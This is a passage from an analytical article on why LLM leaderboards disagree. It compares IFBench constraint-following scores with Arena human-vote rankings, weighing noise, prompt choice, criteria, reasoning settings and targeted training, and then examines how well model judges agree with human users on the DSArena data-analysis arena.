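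Adding a weak model changes the result even more. Tulu 3 8B scored 25.2% on IFBench before its training with verifiers and ranks 351st on Arena. Including it raises the correlation from −0.8 to −0.03. Also adding GPT-4.1, which scored below 50% on IFBench and ranks 152nd on Arena, raises the correlation above 0.3. A researcher could therefore make IFBench appear to agree or disagree with Arena votes by choosing which models to include.

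The dates and settings don't match exactly either. GPT-5.4's scores come from different reasoning settings, "xhigh" on IFBench and "High" on Arena. A model's position on Arena can also change while its rating stays the same. On 18 November, Claude Opus 4.7 was ninth with a rating of 1,501. Four days later it had the same rating but was tenth, because Claude Fable 5.2 had entered above it.

Using Arena's instruction-following category instead would probably change little, since in 2024 its ranking closely followed the overall one.

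Whichever of these choices is made, Claude Opus 4.7 is far ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on Arena and far behind it on IFBench. The same contrast appears between companies. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists each company's best Arena rating in March: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. In the best IFBench scores Ai2 reported two months later, the order was the same except that Anthropic was last instead of first.

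Arena ranks exaggerate the disagreement, because voters preferred Claude only slightly. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to an expected score of about 53% in head-to-head votes. On IFBench, where verifiers score the responses, OpenAI's best model had a large lead over Anthropic's, about 17 percentage points.

### Noise and saturation

Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on IFBench by about three questions out of 294, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance could also account for some of the order on Arena. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, another copy of the ranking, gives the top two models margins of error of 6 points either way, so xAI's one-point lead over Google is too small to show which model is better.

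On IFBench, Gemini 3 Flash beat the best Claude model on Ai2's list by more than 19 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 7 points, so chance can't explain it. Saturation may explain why rankings disagree about which model is first, but not a gap of that size.

### Different prompts

Every IFBench prompt contains a constraint that a program can check, while many Arena prompts contain none. Claude could be excellent at following ordinary requests and still do poorly on IFBench's unusual ones.

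There is good evidence that prompts alone can change how well two rankings agree. Li and colleagues built two sets of 250 prompts from WildChat, one filtered for difficult, specific requests and the other picked at random. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to both. The filtered set's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the random set's. Some of the difference probably arose because easy prompts often fail to show which model is better, which made the random set's ranking noisier.

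Ai2's article also suggests that the choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Despite its poor IFBench result, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which combined IFBench with many tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning. That was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the model ranked near the top both in votes and on a set of mostly objective tests. Its weakness seems specific to something IFBench tests, and voters' taste for pleasant writing can't fully explain its high rank on Arena.

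A different fixed suite, ComplexConstraints, seems to agree better with votes. It contains professional instructions in which some constraints depend on others or must be inferred from context. In results published alongside *DAYJOB*, a test of professional work from the training-data supplier Surge AI, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored highest with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 72.9% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.9%. Carbon was first on Arena in November and Neon was third. But GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost the same as Carbon with 70.8%, was not in Arena's top 15. Having a few of the same models at the top is weak evidence of agreement, particularly since strong models do well on most tests.

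Finding out whether the prompts are responsible would require checking which IFBench constraints Claude fails. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that finds test items relevant to a particular use across many benchmarks, so people can check which items or wordings cause two rankings to differ. If most of Claude's failures came from constraints such as prime-length words, few users would need to care, but failures on word counts or required keywords would be more serious.

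### A different criterion

Voters and verifiers reward different things, even when the prompts are the same. Yoon and colleagues scored one set of IFBench answers for both compliance and quality, and the two scores ranked differently trained versions of the same model in different orders. A model that writes a good summary but misses a contrived constraint would lose on IFBench but might well win a vote.

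This fits Claude's results but doesn't show that Claude makes that trade. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the prompts, researchers could have people vote on the models' IFBench answers. If voters preferred Claude's answers even though those answers broke more constraints, the criterion would explain the difference in rankings, whereas if they preferred Grok's or Gemini's, the prompts would be the more likely cause. This test would take few resources compared with running an arena.

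### Reasoning settings

How much a model reasons before it answers could also affect its IFBench score. Ai2 labels its scores for Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Flash as "Reasoning" and those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as "xhigh", but gives no setting for the Claude models. If the Claude models reasoned less than the other models, some of the gap in scores would come from the difference in settings.

Claude Opus 4.7 scores about the same on Arena at its "High" setting (1,501 points) as at its default (1,494). The difference is equivalent to about one extra win in every hundred votes. In the April ranking, the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Flash ranked 10th and the version with minimal thinking ranked 17th. Neither change is large enough to reverse the order of the two models.

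The effect of reasoning on IFBench scores is harder to estimate. Grok 4.3 scored 81.3% in May with no setting given, and Artificial Analysis listed it at 83.3% with medium effort in November. The two-point difference is within the margin of error. Until someone publishes IFBench results for Opus 4.7 at each of its settings, reasoning remains a possible explanation for part of Claude's low score.

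### Training aimed at one test

The three Claude models on Ai2's list scored within about four points of one another, although they include both Haiku, a small and cheap model, and Opus, a much larger one. If general ability decided the scores, Opus should have done clearly better. Something the Claude models share, such as their training or the settings Artificial Analysis used, probably matters more.

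Training on constraints could easily produce such a gap between companies. Tulu 3 8B gained almost 20 points on IFBench after training on other constraints, without becoming better at ordinary requests. More recently, Nvidia reported in April that its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super scored 72.58% on IFBench, close to GPT-5.4 and well above any Claude model, but Nemotron ranked 218th on Arena in November. Nvidia ran the IFBench test itself, so the comparison with other models' scores is approximate. There is no public evidence that xAI or Google trained for IFBench in particular, or that Anthropic chose not to train for this kind of constraint.

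Companies can also train models to win votes, as Meta did with the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said the released version ranked much lower on Arena because it "actually has no tuning for that at all". Developers rarely confirm so directly that tuning for one test can change a ranking, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

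Training for either test would weaken the agreement between them, and a third test with different constraints would help show which ranking is misleading. If Grok also leads on constraints unlike IFBench's, it is probably better at following them. If its lead disappears, as Liquid AI's large lead on IFEval almost did on IFBench, targeted training is the more likely explanation.

### People and model judges on the same reports

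IFBench and Arena differ in their prompts, answers and criterion, whereas *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) changes only who does the judging. It presents a public arena for data analysis, where users upload their own data and describe a task. Two AI agents each produce a full report with charts and code, and the user picks one without knowing which models made them. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

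Sun and colleagues then had three model judges compare 500 of the same pairs.

| Judge | Same choice as the user | Rank correlation with users (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

These correlations are far below those for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, which reached 0.9 or higher in 2024. Two things would lower the agreement: the reports are much longer and harder to assess than a chat answer, and the models are all fairly strong, since Sun and colleagues included only those that could reliably complete an analysis.

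Sampling noise would also lower the correlation. With 500 comparisons and 12 models, each model appears about 83 times. By a rough calculation, the true value behind the 0.643 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the table can't show which judge is closest to users. The researchers could estimate the noise by splitting the human votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If those two rankings correlated at only 0.7, the judges would be doing about as well as anyone could expect.

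The judges' agreement with users on individual pairs should also be compared with how often people agree with each other. The judges and users made the same choice about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. On Search Arena, human experts agreed with voters 68% of the time. If a second person would agree with a DSArena user no more often than that, the judges' rate is already close to the highest that could be expected.

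Still, some of the disagreement between users and judges follows a pattern. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, while the judges did so in 56.7% on average. The difference was at least 6 points at the low end of its margin of error. Users also preferred reports with more pages. The judges more often chose the agent that had made more tool calls, and in their explanations they emphasized statistical checks and consistent numbers.

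In 37 pairs, all three judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, and the judges chose it 67.6% to 78.4% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that users let good charts outweigh errors, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so their choices were likely to fit that opinion better. The users also knew their own data and what they needed from it. With only 37 pairs, the margin of error on their 40.5% is about 16 points. An independent statistician would have to check the reports to find out who was right.

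DSArena's users can also select reasons for their vote. They selected completeness in 60.9% of the 1,751 votes with a reason, and accuracy in 48.5%. The options include better charts, better code and speed, but none for following the instructions. A user who asked for two charts and received ten could vote against that response, but would have to explain why under "Other".
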